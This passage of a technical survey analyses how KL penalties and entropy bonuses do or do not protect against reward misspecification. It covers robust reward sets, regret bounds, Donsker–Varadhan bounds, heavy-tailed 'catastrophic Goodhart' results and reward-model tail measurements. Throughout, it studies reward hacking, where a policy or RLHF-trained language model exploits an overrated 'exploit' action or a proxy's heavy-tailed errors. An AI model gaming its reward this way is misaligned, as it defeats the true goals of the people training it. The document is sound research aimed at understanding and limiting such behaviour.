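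Liu works out what this saves when the learner can request a sample of the next state for any state and action. With K state–action pairs and H = 1/(1 − γ), the number of samples needed for accuracy ε is on the order of

KH³/(ε × max(ε, τ)),

up to logarithms and apart from a smaller term that doesn't depend on ε. Liu also proves that no algorithm can do better over a wide range of ε. With K = 100, H = 100, ε = 0.1 and no penalty, the formula gives 10¹⁰ samples. With τ = 1 it gives 10⁹.

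The saving applies only if the penalized optimum is the goal. Getting within ε of the ordinary optimum with an entropy bonus requires τ to be about ε/(H log|A|), according to the linear bound on the loss in value. This is smaller than ε, so the formula gives KH³/ε², the same as without a penalty. Liu's analysis also assumes that the learner knows the rewards and estimates only the transition probabilities, so the samples contain no information that could correct a wrong reward.

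Zhao, Ye and colleagues study a learner that must estimate the reward while it acts in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their simpler setting is a contextual bandit, a decision problem with one step per round. For a language model, the context is a prompt, the action is an answer, and the learner receives a noisy score. KL regret is the learner's total shortfall in penalized value over T rounds, relative to the policy that maximizes that value.

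Their algorithm fits a reward function to the scores, adds a bonus where the estimate is uncertain to encourage the learner to try answers that might be good, and tilts the reference by the result. Zhao and colleagues prove that KL regret is at most proportional to (log T)/τ times measures of the size and complexity of the set of candidate reward functions. Earlier analyses without strong assumptions about the reference's coverage gave bounds that grow as √T. They also prove logarithmic regret for MDPs with a fixed number of steps.

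The improvement comes from the loss being quadratic in the estimation error. If the error after t rounds is about 1/√t, a loss proportional to the error adds up to about 2√T over T rounds, while a loss proportional to the squared error adds up to about log T. After 10,000 rounds, these totals are about 200 and roughly 10. But as τ falls, the factor 1/τ grows and the advantage disappears.

### Two meanings of misspecification

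Zhao and colleagues assume that the set of candidate reward functions contains the reward that generates the scores. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It defines ζ as the best candidate's largest error over all contexts and actions. Its bound for contextual bandits adds a term proportional to Tζ²/τ to the logarithmic term. For tasks with H steps, the added term is proportional to H³Tζ²/τ, where ζ now measures how well the candidates can fit the Bellman targets. The basic algorithms must be given ζ, although the paper outlines a way to choose among several guesses.

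This extra term grows in proportion to the number of rounds T. With ζ = 0.1 and τ = 1, Tζ²/τ is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after 100,000. More data cannot remove the error, because no candidate fits the reward any better.

Misspecification here means that the model is too simple to represent the reward it is learning. In the three-action example, suppose a learner receives scores based on the true reward but has to give the actions good and exploit the same rating. Their true rewards are 2 and −4, so the best shared rating is −1, which is off by 3 for each. A model that could rate the two actions separately would reduce ζ to 0 and would then learn from the scores that exploit is bad.

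A proxy that departs from human intent is a different problem, because the scores themselves are wrong. If human raters are fooled by the exploit answer and give it an average of 6, a flexible enough model will learn to score it 6. The theorem treats the average score as the true reward, so ζ is 0 even though Δ is 10.

Hong and colleagues caution that their results cover uniformly bounded errors and light-tailed noise, in which extreme values are very rare. They cite evidence that a KL penalty alone may fail under broader forms of reward misspecification, particularly heavy-tailed errors.

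The three-action example shows that KL regret can be a poor measure of performance on the true objective. At τ = 1, a learner that has fully learned the proxy has no further regret by the theorem's measure. Under the true reward with the same penalty, its policy is worth 0.80 per round and the best policy is worth 1.52, so it loses about 725 points over a thousand rounds.

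## The penalty as a game against an adversary who changes the reward

Faster convergence and averaging do not correct a reward error, so any protection against it has to come from the penalized optimum. The main formal argument treats this optimum as the solution of a game. One player chooses a policy, and an imagined adversary then changes the rewards to make that policy do as badly as possible, within limits that depend on the penalty. The penalized optimum is the policy with the best worst-case result. This policy earns at least its penalized value under every reward the adversary could have chosen.

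Ortega and Lee described this game in 2014 for a single decision with a KL penalty, as Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues recount in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022). Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka proved a version for any concave objective in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021). Brekelmans and colleagues worked out which changed rewards the guaranteed minimum return holds for.

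### Writing the penalty as a price

No policy's expected Δ minus its penalty can exceed the smoothed maximum τΩ*(Δ/τ), so for every policy π and every function Δ,

τΩ(π) ≥ Σₐ π(a) Δ(a) − τΩ*(Δ/τ).

For the penalties used here, the best choice of Δ turns this into an equality. Substituting it into the penalized objective gives

Σₐ π(a) r(a) − τΩ(π) = min over Δ of [ Σₐ π(a) (r(a) − Δ(a)) + τΩ*(Δ/τ) ].

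The adversary replaces the reward r with r − Δ, and this change adds τΩ*(Δ/τ) to the objective the adversary is minimizing. If r is the proxy, r − Δ represents the true reward, so Δ has the same sign as the reward error defined earlier. Maximizing both sides over π turns the regularized problem into a max-min problem.

When the policy has a KL penalty, the adversary's penalty for lowering each action's reward by Δ(a) is τ log Σₐ π0(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ). In the three-action example at τ = 1, this penalty is 0.52 for lowering the reward for good by 1, but only 0.0017 for lowering the reward for exploit by 1, because the reference policy almost never takes that action. Lowering the reward for exploit by 10 raises the penalty to 3.14 but takes only 0.81 from the optimal policy, which chooses exploit with probability 0.081. The adversary in the game would therefore never make that change. Real reward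 errors are not subject to this penalty, and the error in the example is exactly that change.

Husain and colleagues state the duality for any concave function of the occupancy measure. This covers reward minus a penalty, and also imitation learning, where the objective is closeness to an expert's behaviour and there is no given reward. The best value of the objective equals the lowest total the adversary can reach by choosing a new reward r′, where the total is the best ordinary return under r′ plus the adversary's penalty for choosing r′. With a KL penalty towards the uniform policy, the adversary's penalty depends only on the state where the change is penalized most, so the adversary can make equally penalized changes in all the other states without increasing it.

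The same duality also connects penalties to Q-learning. For suitable penalties, Husain and colleagues show that the penalized problem has the same optimal value as a problem that allows q to violate the Bellman equation but penalizes violations.

### The robust set for a KL penalty

A price is awkward to interpret as a guarantee, but for a KL penalty it can be replaced by a limit. Adding a constant c to every Δ in a state lowers the policy's expected reward by c and raises the price by c, so the total stays the same. The adversary can therefore restrict itself to changes with a price of zero without losing anything. Changes with a negative price are less harmful still. This leaves the condition

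Σₐ π0(a|s) exp(Δ(s, a)/τ) ≤ 1 in every state s,

which is the robust set that Brekelmans and colleagues derive. If Δ satisfies it, the inequality above gives Σₐ π(a|s) Δ(s, a) ≤ τ KL(π‖π0) in each state. Adding this up over the states the policy visits gives

return under r − Δ ≥ return under r − accumulated KL penalty.

The right-hand side is the penalized value of π. The guarantee holds for every policy, and the policy that maximizes the penalized value has the highest guaranteed value.

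Every term in the condition is positive, so no single term can exceed 1. The proxy can therefore overrate an action by at most τ log(1/π0(a)), which at τ = 1 is 0.51 for plain, 0.92 for good and 6.91 for exploit. The adversary can make the proxy overrate an action most when the reference rarely takes it. It is reasonable to expect errors on those actions if people rated samples from the reference policy, since they saw few examples of them.

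An action cannot reach its limit unless the terms for other actions change too, because the terms share a total of 1. When Δ is zero everywhere, the sum is exactly 1, so the original reward lies on the boundary of the set. Overrating one action then requires underrating another. Brekelmans and colleagues stress that this trade-off forces the adversary to change the rewards of all the actions in a state together.

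A larger τ makes the set larger, because for a fixed Δ the sum is a convex function of 1/τ that equals 1 when 1/τ is zero. So if the sum is at most 1 for some value of 1/τ, it is at most 1 for every smaller value too. As τ approaches zero, the set shrinks to the changes that don't lower any reward.

The shape of this set allows randomness to improve the worst-case return. At τ = 1, the worst-case return over the set is 1.61 for the penalized optimum, 1.40 for the reference policy, and −0.91 for a policy that always exploits. By contrast, when each error could be anything up to ε, the unpenalized policy had the highest worst-case return.

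### The worst case and indifference

The adversary's best reply to a policy π makes the inequality an equality. For a KL penalty, the KL identity shows that this happens at

Δ(s, a) = τ log(π(a|s)/π0(a|s)).

The adversary lowers the reward of every action the policy takes more often than the reference, and raises the reward of every action the policy takes less often. This Δ lies on the boundary of the robust set, because substituting it into the condition gives the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is 1.

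For the penalized optimum, log(π*/π0) equals (q − v*)/τ, so the worst case is simply Δ = q − v*. In the three-action example at τ = 1:

| | plain | good | exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Adversary's Δ | −0.61 | 0.39 | 4.39 |
| Reward after the change | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

Every action is now worth the same to the player, which game theorists call the indifference condition. It holds at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Ortega and Lee pointed this out for single decisions, and Brekelmans and colleagues extended it to sequences, using q instead of the immediate reward.

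The boat example illustrates the sequential version of the game. With a fair coin as reference and τ = 1, the boat's value on the course is 8.22. The adversary lowers the reward for circling from 1 to 0.82 and raises the prize for finishing from 8 to 8.22. Circling forever then earns 0.82/0.1 ≈ 8.22, the same as finishing at once or any mixture of the two.

This affects how to interpret a second theorem of Husain and colleagues, which shows that the regularized policy is also optimal, without the penalty, for the worst-case reward. They call the result striking, but under a KL penalty whose reference gives every action some probability, every other policy is optimal for that reward too. The regularized policy differs from the others in its worst-case performance over the whole set of rewards.

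Brekelmans and colleagues checked the condition in a grid world where the agent gained 5 for picking up a pill and lost 1 for stepping into water. In the square next to the goal, the adversary lowered the reward for moving towards the goal and raised the rewards for moving towards the water. These changes gave all the actions in a state the same value, which confirmed that the learned policies were optimal. A policy that is not optimal also has a worst-case Δ, but that Δ does not make the values of its actions equal.

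Indifference can also fail when the penalty lets the policy exclude some actions entirely. In one example, two actions are worth 1.1 and 0.8, and the penalized policy always takes the first. The adversary changes the values to 1.05 and 0.95, so the excluded action is still worse.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The floor is the penalized value, which falls as the penalty grows stronger. A larger τ therefore extends the guarantee to more rewards but lowers the value guaranteed under each. The next table compares the floor with what the policy earns under the true reward in the three-action example.

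| Penalty weight τ | Floor for rewards in the robust set | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|
| τ → ∞ | 1.404 | 1.394 |
| 4 | 1.438 | 1.444 |
| 2 | 1.478 | 1.470 |
| 1 | 1.606 | 1.187 |
| 0.5 | 2.621 | −3.191 |
| τ → 0 | 6 | −4 |

The true reward falls below the floor in every row except τ = 4. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees the floor only for errors in the robust set. The example's error, (0, 0, 10), lies outside that set for every τ, because the sum in the condition, 0.999 + 0.001 × exp(10/τ), is always greater than 1.

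No choice of τ brings this error into the set. Because the exponential is convex, Σ π0 exp(Δ/τ) is at least exp(Σ π0 Δ/τ), so the condition can hold only if the average of Δ under π0 is zero or less. The set therefore excludes every true reward whose average under the reference policy is lower than the proxy's. In the example, the average error under the reference policy is 0.01, which is small but positive.

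An error of 10 on exploit can belong to the set if the proxy also underrates the ordinary answers. At τ = 2, the proxy has to underrate both plain and good by about 0.32. At τ = 1, no amount of underrating is enough, because 10 exceeds exploit's limit of 6.91.

The boat's error is also outside the set. The proxy overrates circling by 1 and is correct about finishing, so with a fair coin and τ = 1 the sum is ½e + ½ ≈ 1.86. The boat's true return is 7.0, which is below the floor of 8.22.

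These cases are common. Reward hacking is usually described as exploiting a proxy that is accurate for most actions and too generous for a few, and a Δ of that kind always fails the condition if the reference can take the overrated actions. Subtracting a constant from the proxy can bring such an error into the set, but it also lowers the floor. The next section uses this to derive a bound.

The theorem gives a floor on what the penalized policy earns when the true reward is in the robust set, but another policy could still do much better. Suppose the proxy is right about plain and exploit but underrates good by 10, so that good is really worth 12. This error is in the robust set for every τ. At τ = 1, the penalized policy earns 7.91, well above the floor of 1.61, but always choosing good would earn 12.

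### The dispute over entropy

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, studied the same game for the entropy bonus and reached conclusions that seem to conflict with those of Brekelmans and colleagues. In the notation used here, the set they analyse for different temperatures is

Σₐ exp(Δ(s, a)/τ) ≤ 1 in every state.

This is the KL condition without the reference policy. When Δ is zero, the sum equals the number of actions, so the original reward is not in the set. Each term must be at most 1, so the adversary can only raise rewards. If it raises them all equally, it must raise them by at least τ log|A|, which for three actions is 1.10 at τ = 1 and 4.39 at τ = 4.

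The set of rewards also shrinks as the temperature τ grows, so Eysenbach and Levine concluded, to their own surprise, that a higher temperature can make a policy less robust. They note that more robustness is not always better, since a policy that is robust to everything may have to do nothing. They also ask, conversely, which other rewards the set covers if it must contain one particular changed reward, and conclude that it covers more of them at a higher temperature.

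Brekelmans and colleagues reply that one should analyse the entropy bonus as a KL penalty towards the uniform policy. The two objectives differ only by a constant, τ log|A| per decision. With the uniform reference included, the condition becomes Σₐ exp(Δ(s, a)/τ) ≤ |A|. The set of allowed rewards then contains the original reward and grows with τ.

Applying an entropy bonus to the three-action example shows where the disagreement comes from:

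| τ | Floor with entropy bonus | Expected proxy reward | Floor with KL to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.02 | 5.90 | 4.93 |
| 4 | 8.01 | 4.24 | 3.62 |

The policy in each row is the same under both descriptions. With the entropy bonus, the floor includes the bonus and exceeds 6, the highest reward available. No policy could earn that much under the original reward, so the set excludes that reward. A higher temperature raises the floor, so fewer rewards meet it. With the KL penalty, the floor is below what the policy earns under the proxy, and it falls as τ rises, so more rewards meet it.

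Each set is therefore correct for its own floor. The KL version is more useful, because a guarantee that fails for the unchanged reward is hard to interpret. Brekelmans and colleagues conclude that stronger regularization is more robust, but only in the sense that a weaker guarantee holds for more rewards. The policy does not necessarily achieve a higher return under any particular one of them. The error in the example is outside both sets.

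### Experiments with maximum-entropy policies

Eysenbach and Levine tested their reward result on four simulated control tasks. They compared soft actor-critic with a similar algorithm that lacks the entropy bonus, and also with fictitious play, a method that repeatedly trains against adversarial rewards. They scored all the policies on the worst-case reward, r − log π. Soft actor-critic and the algorithm without the bonus both did well on the ordinary reward, but only soft actor-critic did well on the worst-case one.

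This experiment is weak evidence about misspecified rewards. The average of r − log π is the expected reward plus the entropy, which soft actor-critic maximizes, apart from the weight on the entropy. The experiment therefore confirms that the algorithm optimizes its own objective, but doesn't test the policy on a reward that is wrong for some independent reason.

A smaller experiment is closer to the designer's problem. Suppose the designer has several candidate rewards and doesn't know which is the true one. Eysenbach and Levine look for a training reward whose robust set contains all the candidates, then train a policy on it with the entropy bonus. They tried this on ten one-step problems, each with five actions and five candidate rewards. On average, the resulting policies achieved 91 percent of the best possible worst-case reward. A policy trained on the lowest candidate reward for each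 action achieved 56 percent, and choosing actions at random achieved 60 percent.

The same idea works in the three-action example if the designer suspects that the exploit action might be worth −4. Training with the KL penalty on the rewards (1, 2, −4) covers both that possibility and the original proxy. At τ = 1, the floor is 1.52, and the policy earns 1.64 under the true reward instead of 1.19. This improvement depends on the designer knowing which action might be overrated, because the penalty cannot provide that information.

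Most of Eysenbach and Levine's other experiments changed the environment, not the reward. In one, a simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal and was then tested with an obstacle added. The policy trained with an entropy weight of 0.01 had learned many routes and often got around the obstacle, while the policy trained with a weight of 0.00001 nearly always hit it. Both policies came from the same code, so this comparison isolates the effect of the entropy bonus better than comparing two algorithms would.

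In a second test, the puck was moved to the side after 20 steps. Policies with different entropy weights did equally well without the disturbance, but only the one with the largest weight coped with large displacements. In a third test, the arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm looked for the worst position for the hole. Both policies succeeded almost every time when the hole moved only slightly. When it moved 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the entropy-regularized policy succeeded, and beyond that neither did.

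Eysenbach and Levine also compared the entropy bonus with adding noise to a deterministic policy. In a navigation task with low-reward regions near the start, the entropy-regularized policy was nearly deterministic while it passed them and became more random afterwards. It often avoided an obstacle that appeared only in the test. Adding constant noise to the deterministic policy also got it past the obstacle, but pushed the agent into the low-reward regions. On tasks where the test changed the masses of objects, a policy trained with a large entropy weight performed about as well as, or better than, two methods designed for robustness.

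These results support the idea that a policy with several ways of doing a task can cope when one of them stops working. They are less informative about reward hacking, where the action that the proxy favours keeps working and the problem is its high score.

### Changed dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine also prove a result about changed transition probabilities by converting the change into a change in the reward. If p is the original probability of a transition and p̃ the changed one, log p − log p̃ replaces Δ. To make this substitution, they take the logarithm of the return, which requires all rewards to be positive.

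The logarithm has a consequence for how one can use the theorem. To get a guarantee for a reward r over a task of T steps, one has to train on a different, pessimistic reward:

r̄ = (1/T) log r + entropy of the next state.

With this pessimistic reward, the maximum-entropy objective gives a lower bound on performance under every dynamics in a certain set. When the actions are discrete, the limit that defines the set is at least T times the policy's average entropy, so a more random policy has a looser limit. The guarantee does not apply to a policy trained on r itself, as people normally do with soft actor-critic. Eysenbach and Levine say the pessimistic reward may be hard to compute without a good model of the dynamics, unless the environment is equally random everywhere.

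The set can also exclude simple changes. In their example with normally distributed noise, the adversary can shift the average next state only if it also increases the variance. They add that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust to the more conventional sets used in robust control.

### From uncertainty sets to penalties

The derivations so far start with a penalty and find which changes to the reward it protects against. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) starts instead with a robust MDP, in which the designer specifies a set of possible rewards or transition probabilities and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set.

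Suppose the transitions are known and the reward is r₀ + ρ, where ρ can be anything in a set R. Derman and colleagues add the perturbation, so their ρ is −Δ here. In each state, the adversary can lower the expected reward by at most

Ω(π) = max over ρ in R of [ −Σₐ π(a) ρ(a) ].

Evaluating a policy in the robust MDP is provably the same as evaluating it in an ordinary MDP with this Ω as the penalty. Regularized policy iteration can therefore solve the robust problem without solving a separate worst-case problem in every round. This requires the uncertainty to be independent from state to state. Without that assumption, robust MDPs can be computationally intractable.

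The form of the penalty depends on the shape of R. If each reward can be off by up to ε independently, the penalty is a constant ε and doesn't change which policy is best. If the vector of errors in a state has Euclidean length at most ε, the penalty is ε times the square root of Σ π(a)². The errors then can't all be large at once, so hedging across actions reduces the worst-case loss. With two equally good actions and ε = 1, always choosing one loses up to 1, while tossing a coin loses at most 0.71.

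Derman and colleagues can obtain a KL penalty this way only if the set of allowed reward changes depends on the policy. Brekelmans and colleagues describe this set as limiting the change for each action separately, and the worst case reaches all of these limits at once. Since they subtract Δ from the reward, the limit must be Δ(a) ≤ τ log(π(a)/π0(a)). Their printed formula makes this a lower bound on Δ(a), which would let the adversary reduce rewards without limit.

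For the optimal policy in the three-action example at τ = 1, the limits are −0.61, 0.39 and 4.39. The limit of −0.61 means that the proxy must underrate plain by at least 0.61, so this set excludes the original reward. For the reference policy, all three limits are zero. Because the set changes with the policy, it cannot express a fixed belief about which rewards are possible. The set of Brekelmans and colleagues contains this one, includes the original reward and stays the same for every policy.

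Because the papers use different signs, it helps to put the sets in one notation, with Δ always subtracted from the reward:

| Source | How the paper writes the changed reward | What the adversary may choose | Does the set change with the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husain and colleagues | r′, with a price on r − r′ | Any Δ, at a price | No |
| Eysenbach and Levine | r̃, with r − r̃ in the exponent | Σ exp(Δ/τ) ≤ 1 | Not in this version; their main theorem averages over the states the policy visits |
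| Brekelmans and colleagues | r − Δr | Σ π0 exp(Δ/τ) ≤ 1 | No |
| Derman and colleagues, KL case | r₀ + ρ, so ρ = −Δ | Δ ≤ τ log(π/π0) for each action | Yes |

Derman and colleagues conclude that a policy penalty accounts only for uncertain rewards. Uncertain transitions need a second penalty that depends on the value function, because the same error in a transition probability has a larger effect when the possible next states differ more in value. Suppose circling has an unexpected 5 percent chance of ending the boat's race without a prize. If staying on the course is worth 10, the action value of circling falls by 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. If staying is worth 1, it falls by 0.045, a difference that a penalty based only on the action probabilities does not account for.

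They call an MDP with both penalties twice regularized and prove that, under mild conditions, its Bellman operators still bring any two guesses of the value function closer together. An extended version, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023), adds a form of Q-learning with a convergence proof and reports that the method works on small tabular problems and simulated physical tasks.

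This is compatible with Eysenbach and Levine's theorem about dynamics. The theorem uses only an entropy bonus, but its pessimistic reward already contains a term for the randomness of the transitions. In both approaches, a guarantee against changed dynamics requires more than the policy penalty on the original reward.

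## When a KL penalty protects the true reward and when it does not

The penalized policy keeps its guaranteed return only if the true reward lies in the robust set, and in ordinary reward hacking the true reward lies outside it. A weaker guarantee covers every reward error, but its strength depends on how often the reference policy takes the actions that the proxy badly overrates.

### A bound for any reward error

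The inequality behind the adversary's price also limits a policy's expected error in each state:

Σₐ π(a|s) Δ(s, a) ≤ τ KL(π‖π0) + c(s).

Here c(s) = τ log Σₐ π0(a|s) exp(Δ(s, a)/τ) is the adversary's price for the error Δ. Probability theorists call this bound the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Hong and colleagues begin their analysis with the same formula, using the reward in place of Δ. Since the true reward is the proxy minus Δ, a problem with one decision satisfies

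true reward of π ≥ penalized value of π − c.

In the three-action example, c is τ log(0.999 + 0.001 × exp(10/τ)), which gives:

| Penalty weight τ | Penalized value | c | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.421 | 0.020 | 1.401 | 1.420 |
| 4 | 1.438 | 0.044 | 1.394 | 1.444 |
| 2 | 1.478 | 0.275 | 1.203 | 1.470 |
| 1 | 1.606 | 3.137 | −1.531 | 1.187 |
| 0.5 | 2.621 | 6.546 | −3.925 | −3.191 |

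With several steps, we subtract c(s) at every state the policy visits, discounted like a reward. For the boat with a fair coin as the reference policy and τ = 1, c is log(½e + ½) ≈ 0.62 per decision, and the discounted number of decisions is about 2.16. The bound is therefore 8.22 − 1.34 ≈ 6.9, close to the true return of 7.0.

An action with error x and reference probability p contributes p × exp(x/τ) to the average inside the logarithm. The correction c stays small only if p is well below exp(−x/τ), so large errors must be exponentially rare under the reference. The exploit action has an error of 10 and a reference probability of 0.001. At τ = 2, exp(−10/τ) is 0.0067, well above 0.001, so c stays small. At τ = 1, it is 0.000045, far below 0.001, and c becomes too large for the bound to be useful.

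At τ = 1 the bound is also much too pessimistic, because it allows for a policy that tilts the reference by the error instead of the proxy. That policy takes the exploit action 96 percent of the time, while the actual policy takes it 8 percent of the time. A better bound uses the actual policy's KL divergence from the reference, which is 0.39 nats. The inequality holds with any positive number in place of τ, whatever weight the training used. Replacing τ with 2.1 limits the expected error to 1.05 and guarantees a true reward of at least 0.95. No better guarantee follows from the divergence alone, because some policy with the same divergence has an expected error of 1.05.

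The bound can also show that training helps. At τ = 8 it guarantees 1.401, slightly more than the 1.394 that the reference earns. For large τ, the penalized value is roughly the reference's average proxy reward plus the proxy's variance divided by 2τ, and c is roughly the average error plus the error's variance divided by 2τ. A strongly penalized policy therefore provably beats the reference if the proxy has a higher variance than its error across the reference's answers, as in the example, where the variances are 0.26 and 0.10.

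Using the bound requires an estimate of c, which is difficult to get when errors are rare. A reviewer who checks 1,000 answers from the reference has a 37 percent chance of seeing no exploit answer. The reviewer would then estimate c as zero for every τ, and even τ = 0.5 would look safe.

If the error is normally distributed under the reference, with mean m and standard deviation s, then c = m + s²/(2τ). Replacing τ with the value that gives the tightest bound shows that a policy at divergence K has expected error at most m + s√(2K). With m = 0 and s = 1, this bound is 2 at K = 2 nats and 4 at K = 8 nats.

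The same square root also limits the gain from training. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the improvement in reward over the reference grows no faster than √KL if the reward under the reference has sub-Gaussian tails, meaning tails at least as thin as those of a normal distribution. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a limit of this form for the true reward when answers are selected using a proxy. A tight KL budget therefore limits both the harm from reward errors and the benefit from correct rewards, at similar rates.

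### Heavy tails

The correction c can be infinite when errors have no upper limit. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability e^(−x) for every x ≥ 0. If τ > 1, the penalty is strong enough to give a finite bound, with c = −τ log(1 − 1/τ). This is 1.15 at τ = 4 and 2.64 at τ = 1.1. If τ ≤ 1, c is infinite.

If the error is heavy-tailed, no penalty is strong enough to make the bound informative. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x, multiplied by e^(ax), grows without limit as x increases, for every a > 0. The average of exp(Δ/τ) is then infinite for every τ, and so is the bound. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, the formula for the penalized value is also infinite, and the penalized problem has no optimal policy because for any policy there is another with a higher value.

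Kwa and colleagues construct such policies by choosing a threshold t and raising the probability of a reward above t from its tiny original value p to C/t, where C is a constant. They keep the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. Rewards above t average more than t, so the average reward rises by at least about C. The KL divergence from the original policy is roughly (C/t) × log(1/p). With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls to zero as t increases.

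If a reward exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x ≥ 1, rewards above 10,000 have a probability of one in 100 million. Raising that probability to 0.001 produces a KL divergence of 0.001 × log(100,000) − 0.001 ≈ 0.0105 nats. The general argument guarantees that the expected reward rises by about 10, but it actually rises by about 20 because rewards above 10,000 average 20,000. Raising the probability of rewards above 1 million to 0.0001 instead increases the expected reward by about 200, with a smaller KL divergence of 0.0017 nats.

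Making the same change, a probability of 0.001 for rewards above 10,000, has very different costs under other distributions:

| Probability that the reward exceeds x | Tail | Gain in average reward | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/x² | Heavy | 20 | 0.0105 |
| exp(−√x) | Heavy | 10 | 0.092 |
| exp(−x) | Light | 10 | 10 |
| Standard normal | Light | 10 | 50,000 |

Kwa and colleagues also prove the converse. If the reward is light-tailed, bounding the KL divergence also bounds the average reward, and any gain over the reference vanishes as the divergence goes to zero. This follows from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, with the reward in place of Δ.

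The result extends to language models because we can again treat a whole answer as a single action. We reweight complete answers according to their rewards, then work out the token probabilities that produce the new distribution. The KL divergences at successive tokens add up to the divergence between the two distributions over complete answers, so the KL penalty is as small as in the single-action case.

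The proxy reward of these policies grows without limit, but if the true reward is light-tailed, their average true reward can't rise much above the reference's because their KL divergence is close to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result establishes only that such policies exist, not that they do much worse than the reference under the true reward. If the true reward has no heavy tail on the negative side either, they can't do much worse.

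### Whether training would find these policies

The theorem proves that some policies have very high proxy reward and small KL divergence, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues point out that many other policies also score highly. They think it more likely that, with a fixed penalty weight, the proxy reward and the divergence both grow without limit, in which case the true reward might also grow.

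They are more worried about training that caps the KL divergence or adjusts the penalty to hold the divergence at a target. They argue informally, considering a model that can change the quality of its answers, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme each hack is. More extreme hacks increase the KL divergence, so to stay under a cap the model must hack less often or give up quality. Once hacks supply most of the proxy reward, giving up quality reduces that reward less than hacking less often does. The true reward then probably ends up near the reference model's, although they do not prove this.

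Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It can't select extreme answers with as little divergence from the reference as the constructed policies do. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study tails of the form exp(−x^θ), which are heavy when θ is below 1. They prove that the gain from best-of-n grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). For θ = ½, the best of 1,000 answers has an average proxy reward of about 58, compared with 2 for a single answer. Its divergence from the reference is at most 5.9 nats. With that much divergence, a policy free to choose any probabilities could reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward.

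Bounded rewards rule out unlimited gains. If all proxy rewards lie within 10 points of each other, a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats can raise the average by at most 0.72 points. Clipping a reward bounds it, but can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose real profits are heavy-tailed. If the designer clips its reward, the agent has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

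### Light tails and independent errors

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the average true reward under the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. This holds even if the errors are large.

The exponential tilt explains why. If the proxy is V + X, where V is the true reward and X the error, then

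exp((V + X)/τ) = exp(V/τ) × exp(X/τ).

Suppose the proxy reward is V + X, where V is the true reward and X is an error independent of V under the reference policy. With KL penalty coefficient τ, the optimal policy reweights the reference by exp(V/τ) · exp(X/τ). Because V and X are independent, the factor for X doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the policy's true reward is exactly what it would be with a perfect proxy and the same τ. For example, if V is standard normal, X is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 3, and τ = 0.5, the average true reward is 2 and the average proxy reward is 20. The error raises the policy's KL divergence from the reference from 2 nats to 20 but doesn't change the true reward.

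Kwa and colleagues state the theorem for light tails in general, but letting τ fall to zero requires an optimal policy at every τ. With exponential tails, no optimal policy exists below some positive τ. The limit therefore requires tails thinner than any exponential, such as normal tails.

Similar results hold without a KL penalty for a simpler kind of optimization, which samples from the reference policy and keeps only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the remaining answers grows without limit if the error's tail is thin enough. If the error has a heavy tail and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter one, the average returns to its value under the reference policy. This happens because a very high proxy reward then nearly always comes from an extreme error, so it provides almost no information about the true reward.

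The independence assumption is the weakest part of the optimistic result. In the three-action example, the error is bounded and therefore light-tailed, but it falls entirely on the worst action, and the true reward at τ = 0.5 is −3.19. Light tails ensure that a strong enough penalty limits the damage, but not that a weaker penalty leads to a better policy.

Assuming that the proxy is right on average at every level of quality isn't enough either. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, the true reward V is standard normal. The proxy is exact when V is outside the range from −1 to 1, and has a normal error with standard deviation 2 inside it. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling answers with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true reward of answers above a threshold score tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because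 better answers within the noisy range pass the threshold more often, but either way the true reward stops growing.

Earlier experiments found that optimizing small reward models eventually lowers the true reward. This appears to conflict with measurements by Kwa and colleagues, which suggest that reward models are light-tailed, because light-tailed errors would not have that effect if they were independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on the true reward. They suggest that answers with large errors also have features that people dislike, and call for research into why. They conclude that something other than the KL penalty must explain much of RLHF's success so far.

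### Measurements of reward models

In 2024 Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with both models. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts generated by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on generated text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a less realistic reference policy than a chat model.

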